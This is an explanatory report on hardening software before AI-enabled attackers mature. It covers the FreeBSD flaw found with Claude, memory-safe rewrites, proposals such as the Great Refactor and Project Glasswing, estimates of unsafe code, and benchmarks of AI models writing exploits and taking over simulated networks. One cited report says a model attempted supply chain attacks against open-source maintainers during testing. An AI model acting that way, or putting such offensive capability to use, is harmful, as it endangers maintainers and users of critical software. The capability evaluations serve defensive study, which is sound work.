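# Hardening the world's software before AI attackers mature

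## What is being proposed, and what does hardening software mean?

Hardening software means changing a program, or the surroundings in which it runs, so that attacks on it fail or do less damage. Programmers have hardened individual products for decades. Since about 2023, some researchers, companies and government agencies have proposed a much larger effort to harden the software that banks, hospitals, power grids and armed forces all depend on before artificial intelligence (AI) makes hacking cheap. They would use AI for much of the work, but they are in a hurry because a system that can find security flaws in old code is as useful to an attacker as to the code's owner. By 2026 such systems exist and find flaws in some of the best-defended programs in the world, so part of the time for this work has already passed.

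### One flaw, from mistake to update

The history of one flaw introduces most of the terms needed here. FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs mainly on servers, and one part of it lets other computers read and write a server's files over a network. Requests arrive as packets of data. To check the signature in each packet, a routine copies a piece of the packet into a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory. The routine did not check whether the piece would fit. According to the FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, the piece could be up to 400 bytes long, much more than the buffer could hold.

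FreeBSD's programmers wrote this code in C, a 1970s language that is called memory-unsafe because its programs can write to memory they should not touch. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a buffer than it can hold, and the surplus bytes overwrite whatever lies next to it. Here the buffer was on the stack, the region of memory where a program also keeps the address to which each routine returns when it finishes. A packet of random data would probably just crash the machine, but an attacker can craft one that replaces the return address and makes the computer run instructions of the attacker's choosing.

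The mistake is therefore a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not permit. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* reports that this vulnerability was 17 years old when Nicholas Carlini found it with the help of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Claude Mythos Preview, a version that Anthropic withheld from general release, also produced a working exploit with no human help after the first prompt. An earlier Claude model had needed substantial guidance to do so. A vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix is available is a zero-day. People who find one usually tell the maintainers (those who review and release changes to the software) in private, and publish after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure.

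On 24 March 2026 markj wrote a small fix, or patch, that checks whether the data fits before the routine copies it. Two days later the project added the patch to seven branches of the system within about 25 minutes. Roughly three hours after that, FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory under CVE-2026-4747, the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

None of this protected a server until someone installed the update. FreeBSD offered no workaround, so administrators had to either fetch the new version and restart the machine, or download the patch, verify its signature and recompile the system's core. Anyone on a release that the project no longer supported had to move to a newer one first. The urgency was also hard to judge from the advisory, because one paragraph describes an attacker who needs no login and the next describes an authenticated user. The patch gap is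 the time from when a flaw is disclosed or fixed until the fix is installed on a given machine, so it varies from machine to machine.

In a February 2025 *Secure by Design Alert*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI called buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because manufacturers have long had well-documented ways to prevent them.

### Three ways to remove flaws

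AI-assisted patching keeps the existing code and fixes its flaws one at a time, as happened at FreeBSD. Until recently, defenders relied on fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs to make it fail, and on a few experts who read the source code and reason about it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explained in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that fuzzing reaches some parts of a program much better than others and that these experts are scarce. AI models now do the experts' kind of reading. AI-assisted patching applies to every type of coding flaw, including logic errors unrelated to memory. Flaws the model overlooks remain, and programmers can still add new ones because the programming language permits the same mistakes.

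A memory-safe rewrite instead replaces the code with a version in a language such as Rust, Go or Java, which prevents stray reads and writes by design. Rust is the usual choice for replacing C because it is also fast. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks strict rules about memory use, and checks while the program runs catch most of the remaining memory errors. If FreeBSD's routine had been written in ordinary Rust, the overlong packet would have stopped it and perhaps taken the service down, but the sender would not have gained control. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* states that the guarantee holds only if neither the program nor any code it depends on uses "unsafe" Rust, which is code marked as exempt from some of the compiler's memory rules. A safe program that calls an old C library is still exposed through that library.

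*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that rewriting C and C++ code in a memory-safe language would remove around 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities. The rest would remain, and they can be serious. Log4j, a widely used logging library, was written in Java, which is memory-safe, yet in 2021 a flaw in it let state hackers and ransomware gangs into systems around the world.

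Formal verification is the most thorough method. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets it on every possible input. An attempt to prove that FreeBSD's routine never writes outside its buffer would have failed at the missing check. A proof rules out every flaw that the specification excludes, but the program may still have flaws it doesn't cover. The guarantee also holds only if certain hardware, software and assumptions, called the trusted computing base, are correct. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued for AI-written proofs in May 2026 but cautioned that proofs can miss critical assumptions, according to a summary by Bankless (2026).

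Many break-ins do not depend on a coding flaw. An intruder may use a stolen password, enter a database that its owner misconfigured and left open to the internet, or persuade an employee to approve a payment. In each case, the software works as its designers intended. IFP acknowledges this and expects attackers to use such methods more often as memory errors become rarer. Hardening a program's surroundings can limit the damage from a break-in, but it does not repair the weakness that allowed it. Firefox, for example, runs each website in its own isolated process, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to get any further.

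### Who proposes what

Buterin supplied much of the philosophy. In late 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but held that its direction matters as much as its speed, because some inventions favour defenders and others favour attackers. He argued that people should deliberately build inventions that favour defenders, including in cybersecurity, vaccines, clean indoor air and tools against misinformation. He reasoned that the more secure the internet is, the less governments need surveillance and diplomatic pressure to pursue individual hackers. He calls the programme d/acc, which *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The political half matters to him as much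 as the technical half, because he fears that where defence is hard, people end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive technology, found one criticism most compelling. His critics said that if very capable AI is three years away, nobody can build all these defences first, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. He accepted much of this. One remedy he suggested was to make the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses for a catastrophe legally liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he favoured having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He does not claim that the defences will be ready in time without such measures.

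DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took up code rewriting in July 2024 with a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). The department has long-lived systems that depend heavily on C. In its announcement, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), the agency argued that two decades of bug-finding tools had not been enough and that language models might now make translation practical at scale. Dan Wallach, who managed the programme, said that a chatbot's attempt at such a translation was "often very good, but not always". To make translation more reliable, TRACTOR's researchers combine language models with static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which examines code as it runs. They aim for Rust of the quality a skilled human would write. According to IT Brew's *DARPA wants automation to cut costs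 of rewriting legacy C code* (2024), Wallach had in mind owners who are done with their legacy code, meaning old software that is costly or risky to change, but cannot pay a team to rewrite it.

TRACTOR is a research program with modest grants. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team from four universities received $5 million. A group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests what the researchers produce, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* summary.

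*The Great Refactor*, an August 2025 proposal by Bradley and Sastry, would use such tools to move 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and companies build on it without paying for its upkeep. Bradley and Sastry argue that market forces will not make this code secure, because each firm protects its own code and nobody is responsible for the shared parts. For example, Dnsmasq, a small networking program inside most versions of Linux and many home routers, had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed overflows that let attackers take over devices remotely.

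Libraries like that are the targets. Bradley and Sastry would start with code that interprets incoming data, code that handles network protocols, and basic system utilities. They would pick projects that much other software depends on, that have few maintainers, and that have enough tests to show whether a translation behaves like the original. The last two criteria often conflict, because projects with few maintainers are seldom well tested.

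They want the work to be run by a focused research organisation, a non-profit with one technical goal and a fixed lifetime. They preferred this to another DARPA project or a government team because it could recruit more easily, accept private money and change course as AI improved. The organisation would also have to get the new libraries adopted by working with existing maintainers, writing migration tools and persuading those who assemble Linux distributions. Its measures of success would include both adoption and finished translations. They estimate that the work would prevent about $2 billion in losses.

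Bradley and Sastry's plan relies heavily on automation. Their budget pays for 43 people, including 15 Rust engineers who would validate the translations. Translating 100 million lines over five years would leave each engineer more than 5,000 lines to validate per working day, far more than anyone can read carefully. Bradley and Sastry say that human review has replaced translation as the main bottleneck. The plan's success therefore depends on a "validation engine", which the organisation would still have to develop, to check automatically whether the old and new code do the same thing.

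Anthropic focused instead on patching. On 7 April 2026 it launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Claude Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other large organisations, and to more than 40 further groups that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let them search their own code before outsiders had a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also sells the model, at set prices once the credits run out. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a broader scheme that security professionals in general can apply to join.

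### The argument in four premises

These proposals differ in method, scale and who would be in charge, but they share an argument that defenders can gain a lasting advantage over attackers. The argument has four premises, and the following sections test each of them. If any one fails outright, hardening may still prevent a good deal of harm, but it will not give defenders that lasting advantage.

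1. **Flaws are finite or preventable.** These are two separate claims, and either would do. Mozilla makes the first: "The defects are finite", because people designed software like Firefox in parts that a human can understand, and so a thorough enough search can come to an end. Mozilla adds a warning that AI-written code could outgrow human comprehension and bring more complex bugs with it. DARPA and IFP rely on the second claim. A language that rules out a whole class of error makes it unnecessary to count them.

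2. **AI cuts the cost of removing flaws.** Finding them is only part of the cost. Bradley and Sastry think the balance could shift markedly towards defenders if removing a vulnerability before release came to cost almost nothing. Cheap discovery without cheap repair would mostly give both sides a longer list. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the bottleneck had already moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find.

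3. **Defenders can act first.** Glasswing depends on this most directly, because its partners had a head start only for as long as attackers lacked a model of the same strength. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027. The Great Refactor's deadline is 2030.

4. **Fixes get installed.** IFP lists slow updating among the limits of its own plan and does not claim to solve it: critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators fear disrupting a system that works. For them a patch like FreeBSD's, two days in the making, can wait a long time for a restart.

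## How much unsafe and outdated code is there, and where does it run?

No one has counted the world's software, so anyone who proposes to harden it has to estimate the size of the job. Many estimates wrongly treat unsafe code and old code as the same thing. C code is memory-unsafe regardless of its age, and legacy code can be in any language.

Decades-old code in COBOL, a business language from the late 1950s, often underlies online banking, airline ticketing and pension payments, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025). COBOL programmers normally give each piece of data a fixed size and seldom handle memory addresses directly, so their programs have few of C's memory errors. The danger comes from the shrinking number of people who understand the code and from hardware that manufacturers no longer support. New C code runs on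 supported hardware and has programmers who understand it, but it is prone to memory errors. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is mostly C and grows by around 400,000 lines every two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). Translation into Rust, which guards against memory errors, would therefore help the kernel far more than it would help a COBOL pension system.

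### Four ways to estimate

The most direct way to estimate how much code exists is to download public source code and count the lines. Copies are the main source of error. By January 2026 the Software Heritage archive (2026) held more than 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects. That figure excludes exact copies, but a copied file with one changed line counts as another unique file. Exact copies are even more common. *Software Provenance Tracking at the Scale of Public Source Code*, which examined the archive when it held 4 billion files, found a "combinatorial explosion" of identical files across successive versions of projects. Repositories also hold tests, abandoned experiments and code that no program runs any more.

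Surveys of companies can cover private code, which makes up most business software, but they depend on employees guessing how much code their employer owns. A third approach is to scan finished products for traces of known libraries. A scan can find libraries that a manufacturer has forgotten it shipped, but it detects only those in the scanner's database and often cannot show whether the product calls them.

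Where nobody can count code or ask about it, the amount has to be extrapolated from something known. Ganssle (2008), in *A Trillion Lines of Code?*, estimated the amount of embedded software, the programs inside devices such as cars, pumps and printers. He started from a figure of 118,000 new embedded projects a year in the United States, doubled it for the world, multiplied by nearly 40 years, and halved the result because the early years were slower, which gave about 5 million projects. A total of a trillion lines would then mean 200,000 lines per project, which he called "certainly high" but probably within a factor of ten. The total also counts a shared library once for every product that contains it.

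All four methods give every line equal weight, even though an attacker can reach code that interprets network packets from unknown senders far more easily than code that formats accounting reports.

### What the public counts show

The best-known count comes from *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by CISA with the FBI and partners in Australia and Canada. It covers 172 projects from a list of critical software maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The agencies used a tool called cloc to count each project's lines of code by language, excluding blank lines and comments. They classed C, C++, assembly and a few other languages as memory-unsafe. They found code in these languages in 52 per cent of the projects, and it made up 173.6 million of the 314.8 million lines, or 55 per cent.

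The 55 per cent figure is too high because the data includes the Linux kernel four times. The annex lists the standard version, one variant for running virtual machines and two for building embedded devices. Without the three variants, which are near-copies, the unsafe lines fall to about 102.5 million and their share to 43 per cent. Other entries look like mistakes. The annex attributes 2.2 million unsafe lines to ua-parser-js, a small JavaScript library that identifies browsers, but none to U-Boot, a boot loader whose developers work mostly in C. CISA did not check cloc's accuracy or remove test code.

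Five projects contain two-thirds of the 102.5 million lines: the kernel, the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and the compilers LLVM and GCC. The median project on the full list has only 25 unsafe lines.

That median is a little misleading, because a project written entirely in a safe language may rely on unsafe libraries. CISA traced these dependencies for three projects. Ansible, a tool for managing servers, has no unsafe code of its own, but its eight dependencies contain about 19,000 unsafe lines. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, also has none of its own, but 44,000 lines when its dependencies are included. Distribution, a program for storing and sharing packaged software, has 10,000 unsafe lines of its own and 227,000 when its 283 dependencies are included. The real figures are higher, because the analysts left out operating system libraries and did not follow every chain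 of dependencies to its end. For example, one of Ansible's dependencies relies on OpenSSL, a large encryption library written in C.

Even for a single program, the number of lines depends on how they are counted. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on the same June 2026 version of the Linux kernel. The highest result, 43.2 million, covers every line of every file, including documentation and blank lines. Another tool, cloc, counted 30.5 million lines of code, of which 28 million were in C and its header files and only about 114,000 were in Rust. The driver for AMD graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated lists of hardware settings. Much driver code is in modules that load only when a computer has the matching hardware, so no machine runs more than a fraction of the kernel.

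In 2024, CISA counted 17.7 million unsafe lines in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome. An October 2025 version packaged by Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, contains 42.4 million lines of C and C++. Chromium is unlikely to have more than doubled in that time, so the package most likely includes outside libraries that the browser's main repository leaves out. The counts for Firefox are much closer. CISA counted 11.1 million unsafe lines, and Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 11.7 million, alongside 3.9 million lines of Rust.

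Nobody outside Microsoft can count how much code Windows contains, because its source is private. Android's code is public, but Google spreads it over hundreds of repositories, many of them imported from other projects, and it includes a Linux kernel. Any total for Android therefore depends on how much of this borrowed code is counted as part of Android.

Debian is a broader sample than CISA's list, because it includes about 38,000 source packages that volunteers considered worth distributing. According to Debian's *Statistics*, the current version, released in August 2025, contains 505 million lines of C and 426 million of C++, together 63 per cent of its 1.49 billion lines. The true share is somewhat lower, because Debian's line counter has no category for Rust or Go. The total also includes duplicated code, such as several versions of the same compiler.

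Debian's C and C++ code grew by about 120 million lines between its 2021 and 2025 releases. Some of that growth came from newly added packages and bundled copies, but the total is still more than the Great Refactor proposes to translate in five years.

### Where the COBOL totals come from

Debian has only about 70,000 lines of COBOL. The language remains in use almost entirely in private systems, so estimates of its worldwide total come from surveys. News articles and sales material often repeat two of these estimates, about 220 billion lines and about 800 billion.

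The smaller total seems to date from the 1990s. In Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021), an anonymous contributor traced a figure of 200 billion lines to a 1997 survey by the research firm DataPro. DataPro surveyed 421 companies that owned mainframes (the large central computers on which most COBOL runs) and scaled their answers up to the whole world. The research company Gartner bought DataPro that year, and later writers credited the number to Gartner. A trade article by Wilkinson cited Gartner for 200 billion lines in 2000, growing by 5 billion a year. Four years of that growth gives 220 billion, the number the software engineer Tim Bray published in *5,000,000,000 per Year* (2004). Bray heard it from the head of a code-conversion company, who had it from Gartner. Reuters was still using the 220 billion figure in 2017, according to The Stack,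 a technology news site.

The larger total, 775 to 850 billion lines, comes from a 2022 survey that Micro Focus, a seller of COBOL tools, commissioned from the polling firm Vanson Bourne. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) says that Micro Focus saw updating the old number as a chance to "own" the COBOL space. The survey collected 1,104 responses. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) explains that respondents estimated how much COBOL their organisation had in production, and that the pollsters weighted the answers by how sure each respondent was and by Micro Focus's own estimates of market size. Only 40 per cent of respondents were very confident in their estimate, and just over a third were developers.

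Two comparisons suggest that the survey's total of 800 billion lines is too high. At Gartner's growth rate, 200 billion lines in 2000 would have become 310 billion by 2022. According to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018), the Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines in active use in 2012, so reaching 800 billion would take more than 2,300 organisations with as much COBOL as one of the world's biggest banks. Even the 1990s totals are hard to believe. Ganssle calculated that 240 billion lines, another figure attributed to Gartner, would have required a million COBOL programmers to write about 10,000 lines each every year for 40 years, allowing for programs since scrapped. He thought both numbers were unusually high. There are certainly billions of lines of COBOL, probably many billions, but every published total is an estimate.

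### The oldest systems in the US government

How much difficulty a legacy system causes its owner depends more on its age, support and documentation than on its lines of code. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at those factors in *Information Technology* (2025). It asked 24 agencies to each name the three systems that most needed modernising, and scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes such as age, operating cost and security risk.

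The 11 worst systems were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known vulnerabilities. One system at the Environmental Protection Agency had flaws that the agency could not fix without replacing the system. Two Treasury systems combined COBOL with assembly language, which is memory-unsafe, so their code was both outdated and unsafe.

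By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019. The Defense Department had no plan for the oldest system in the new review. GAO warned that more systems probably needed attention than it had highlighted. The government has no full list, though a House bill of April 2026 would require agencies to make one, according to CGI, an IT contractor.

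Private companies disclose even less. According to a McKinsey report cited by Insurance Journal, up to 70 per cent of the software used by Fortune 500 companies is at least two decades old. That figure is an upper limit, and a program first developed in 2000 may have little of its original code left.

### A worked estimate of memory-unsafe code

A rough worldwide total adds together open-source software, private software and firmware (the software built into devices). It is meant to cover distinct code in current use, so a library used in a million products counts once.

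The estimate for open-source code starts from Debian's 931 million lines of C and C++. The low value, 0.55 billion lines, removes 41 per cent of them, because the three extra kernels made up that share of the unsafe lines in CISA's data. The middle value, 0.75 billion, assumes that a fifth of the lines are copies. The high value, 1.4 billion, assumes no copies and adds 50 per cent for software that Debian leaves out.

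**Private software.** Almost no private code is available to count. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering professor Arie van Deursen puts Microsoft's C and C++ at a billion lines, though the job advertisement he reproduces gives no total. For the low, middle and high values, we assume that the world's private software amounts to 2, 10 and 50 times his figure.

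**Firmware.** Aircraft control software is written in C, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, and one DARPA-funded team intends its translation tools for aerospace, cars and defence. Ganssle's assumptions give 236,000 new embedded projects a year. If each product stays in use for ten years, about 2.4 million are in service at once, although industrial equipment often lasts much longer. Most of each product's code comes from shared libraries and chip makers, so the three estimates assume 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 lines unique to each product.

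The estimate next narrows the total to code that handles untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker could supply. CISA's annex gives a rough guide to the proportion. Twenty of its projects, including OpenSSL, the web server nginx and the image library libpng, mainly handle network traffic, files or stored data. Together they have about 4.2 million unsafe lines, or 4 per cent of the corrected total. Adding all of Chromium and Firefox raises the share to 32 per cent, which is too high because large parts of a browser never handle raw data from a website. The estimate uses shares of 4, 10 and 30 per cent.

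| Distinct memory-unsafe lines in use | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | 0.55 billion | 0.75 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Private software | 2 billion | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Firmware | 4.8 billion | 24 billion | 120 billion |
| **Total** | **7.4 billion** | **35 billion** | **171 billion** |
| Share handling untrusted input | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| **Total handling untrusted input** | **0.3 billion** | **3.5 billion** | **51 billion** |
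| Open source handling untrusted input | 22 million | 75 million | 420 million |

The high total is 23 times the low one, which shows how uncertain these estimates are. Only the open-source row is based on an actual count. Firmware makes up about two-thirds of every total, and its estimates depend on a rough calculation from 2008, so a better survey of devices would improve the totals more than any further work on public repositories.

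In the middle case, 3.5 billion of the 35 billion lines of memory-unsafe code are exposed, and 75 million of those are open source. The Great Refactor's target of 100 million lines is about the right size for its goal, because it would cover all the exposed open-source code in the low and middle cases and about a quarter of it in the high case. But in the middle case the target is 3 per cent of all exposed code and 0.3 per cent of all memory-unsafe code. The rest belongs to companies that would have to do the work themselves, or sits in devices that may never receive the rewritten code.

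The target of 100 million lines looks harder to reach when it is counted in projects. It is almost the same as the corrected total for CISA's whole list, but most of that total is kernel, browsers and compilers, which are very different from the neglected libraries that Bradley and Sastry have in mind. The twenty input-handling projects average about 208,000 unsafe lines each. Reaching the target would mean translating roughly 480 projects of that size, each with its own tests and with maintainers and users to persuade.

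### Where the flaws and the users are

Choosing those projects well matters more than reaching a round number. IFP says that parsers, network protocols and system utilities have historically produced some of the most severe vulnerabilities. Parsers are risky because they interpret data that somebody else has written. FreeBSD's overflow was likewise in code that handled incoming packets. IFP gives no rate of flaws per thousand lines for such code, so its claim supports a rough order of priority but not an estimate of how many flaws a given rewrite would remove.

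New code also seems to contain more than its share of flaws. Memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in six years, while Google wrote more of its new code in safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. The share could hardly have dropped so fast if the flaws had been spread evenly over the code. Older code probably has fewer flaws because people find and fix the easier mistakes during its first years of use. This is an argument for changing the language of new code before translating the old, but it is weaker now that AI models find flaws that human readers missed for many years, as in FreeBSD.

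A flaw in even a small shared library could affect products that have nothing else in common. CISA found that the unsafe dependencies of otherwise safe programs commonly handle graphics, encryption, compression and connections to C code. Zlib, which compresses data, has about 30,000 unsafe lines, and libpng has 57,000. Both are far smaller than the kernel's AMD driver.

Counting the devices that run a library is harder than counting the library's lines of code. Manufacturers can build free libraries into their products without having to tell anyone, and buyers seldom see a list of them. Working out the number of devices from source code would require tracing every dependency, which CISA considers "possibly intractable". Lists of critical software instead use indirect signs, such as a project's activity on large code-hosting sites, and a widely used project with little activity can score badly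 on that measure. Dnsmasq, for example, runs in many home routers but is not among the 172 critical projects that CISA analyzed.

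## How capable are AI systems at attacking software today?

Whether defenders can still act first depends on what an attacker could do with AI now. Hacking takes at least four abilities. An attacker must find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and usually move through the victim's network from the first machine to those that hold something valuable. The fourth ability is running a campaign, which repeats these steps against many targets for weeks or months. A model can be excellent at one of these and poor at another.

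OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. This threshold combines several abilities and leaves out stealth and the number of targets, so the evidence is easier to sort with separate standards.

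| Ability | What a mature system would do |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Find most of the serious flaws in well-audited code, cheaply and with few false alarms |
| Writing exploits | Turn most usable flaws into exploits that work on up-to-date software with its normal defences on |
| Moving through a network | Reach a chosen goal in a real network while security staff try to stop it |
| Running a campaign | Attack many targets for months with little human help, and recover when defenders respond |

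### Finding flaws

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. It is harder to say how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, notes that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models.

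Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had free credits at the time, so they were also searching far more than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The file-transfer library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners over it before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, although curl may have had few flaws left. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The curl result supports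 the first conclusion more than the second, since four of the five reports were wrong.

### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Exploits are easier to test because they either work or fail. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each AI agent received the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to read a secret that it could reach only by running code without permission. A separate AI judge checked that the agent had used the intended flaw.

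The researchers first switched off the standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. They then repeated every successful attempt with the defences on.

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

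Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's. The first column understates the models' skill, because the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow this kind of attack. Mythos Preview broke in another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, through a flaw other than the assigned one, in most cases because the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. GPT-5.5's attempts cost $35 each on average, or about $260 per successful exploit, including failures.

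*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept V8's normal defences on and measured progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. It gave the models 41 known flaws and their patches, which puts them in the same position as an attacker during the patch gap. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 got that far, on one flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool. Full code execution still leaves the attacker confined to an isolated process, as in Firefox.

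Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several published comparisons of the two models used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which weakens some sceptics' claim that the models were equally good.

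OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above both, with 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The ExploitGym score corresponds to about 380 flaws, though OpenAI may have run the test under different conditions. The model scored only 39.0 per cent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from the previous three months' flaws. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to how well it could exploit a recently patched flaw.

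GPT-6 Astra can also attack software without starting from a known flaw. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets by itself, although the first browser build lacked some of the usual defences. The testing company Irregular tried the model on 226 challenges built from real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against the fully hardened targets.

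### Moving through a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an attack on a second network, modelled on an industrial site.

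AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separate domains for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI did not deliberately leave a route through these defences. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research domain and gave them no other guidance.

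AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

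Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team, human or AI, was watching, and a competent one would have had plenty of time to notice an attack during a 15-hour run. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result is much better evidence about moving inside a network than about getting into one.

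Other conditions made the test harder than attacking a real company, or at least different. Zero Energy has no careless employees, forgotten accounts or outdated servers, all of which help real intruders. It also has no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today. The model might have done better with a human expert guiding it or with a larger budget.

### Running a campaign

None of these tests covers a long campaign against many organisations. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 report, warned that systems able to automate months-long campaigns "may seem distant" but could arrive within years. It was published before Mythos Preview, so its timescale may be too long.

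Computing costs are unlikely to hold attackers back. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. An attacker would also have to stay hidden, replace servers that defenders block and turn stolen access into money, and the AISI tests measure none of this. Criminals already use AI agents for parts of the work. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

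### How fast the models are improving

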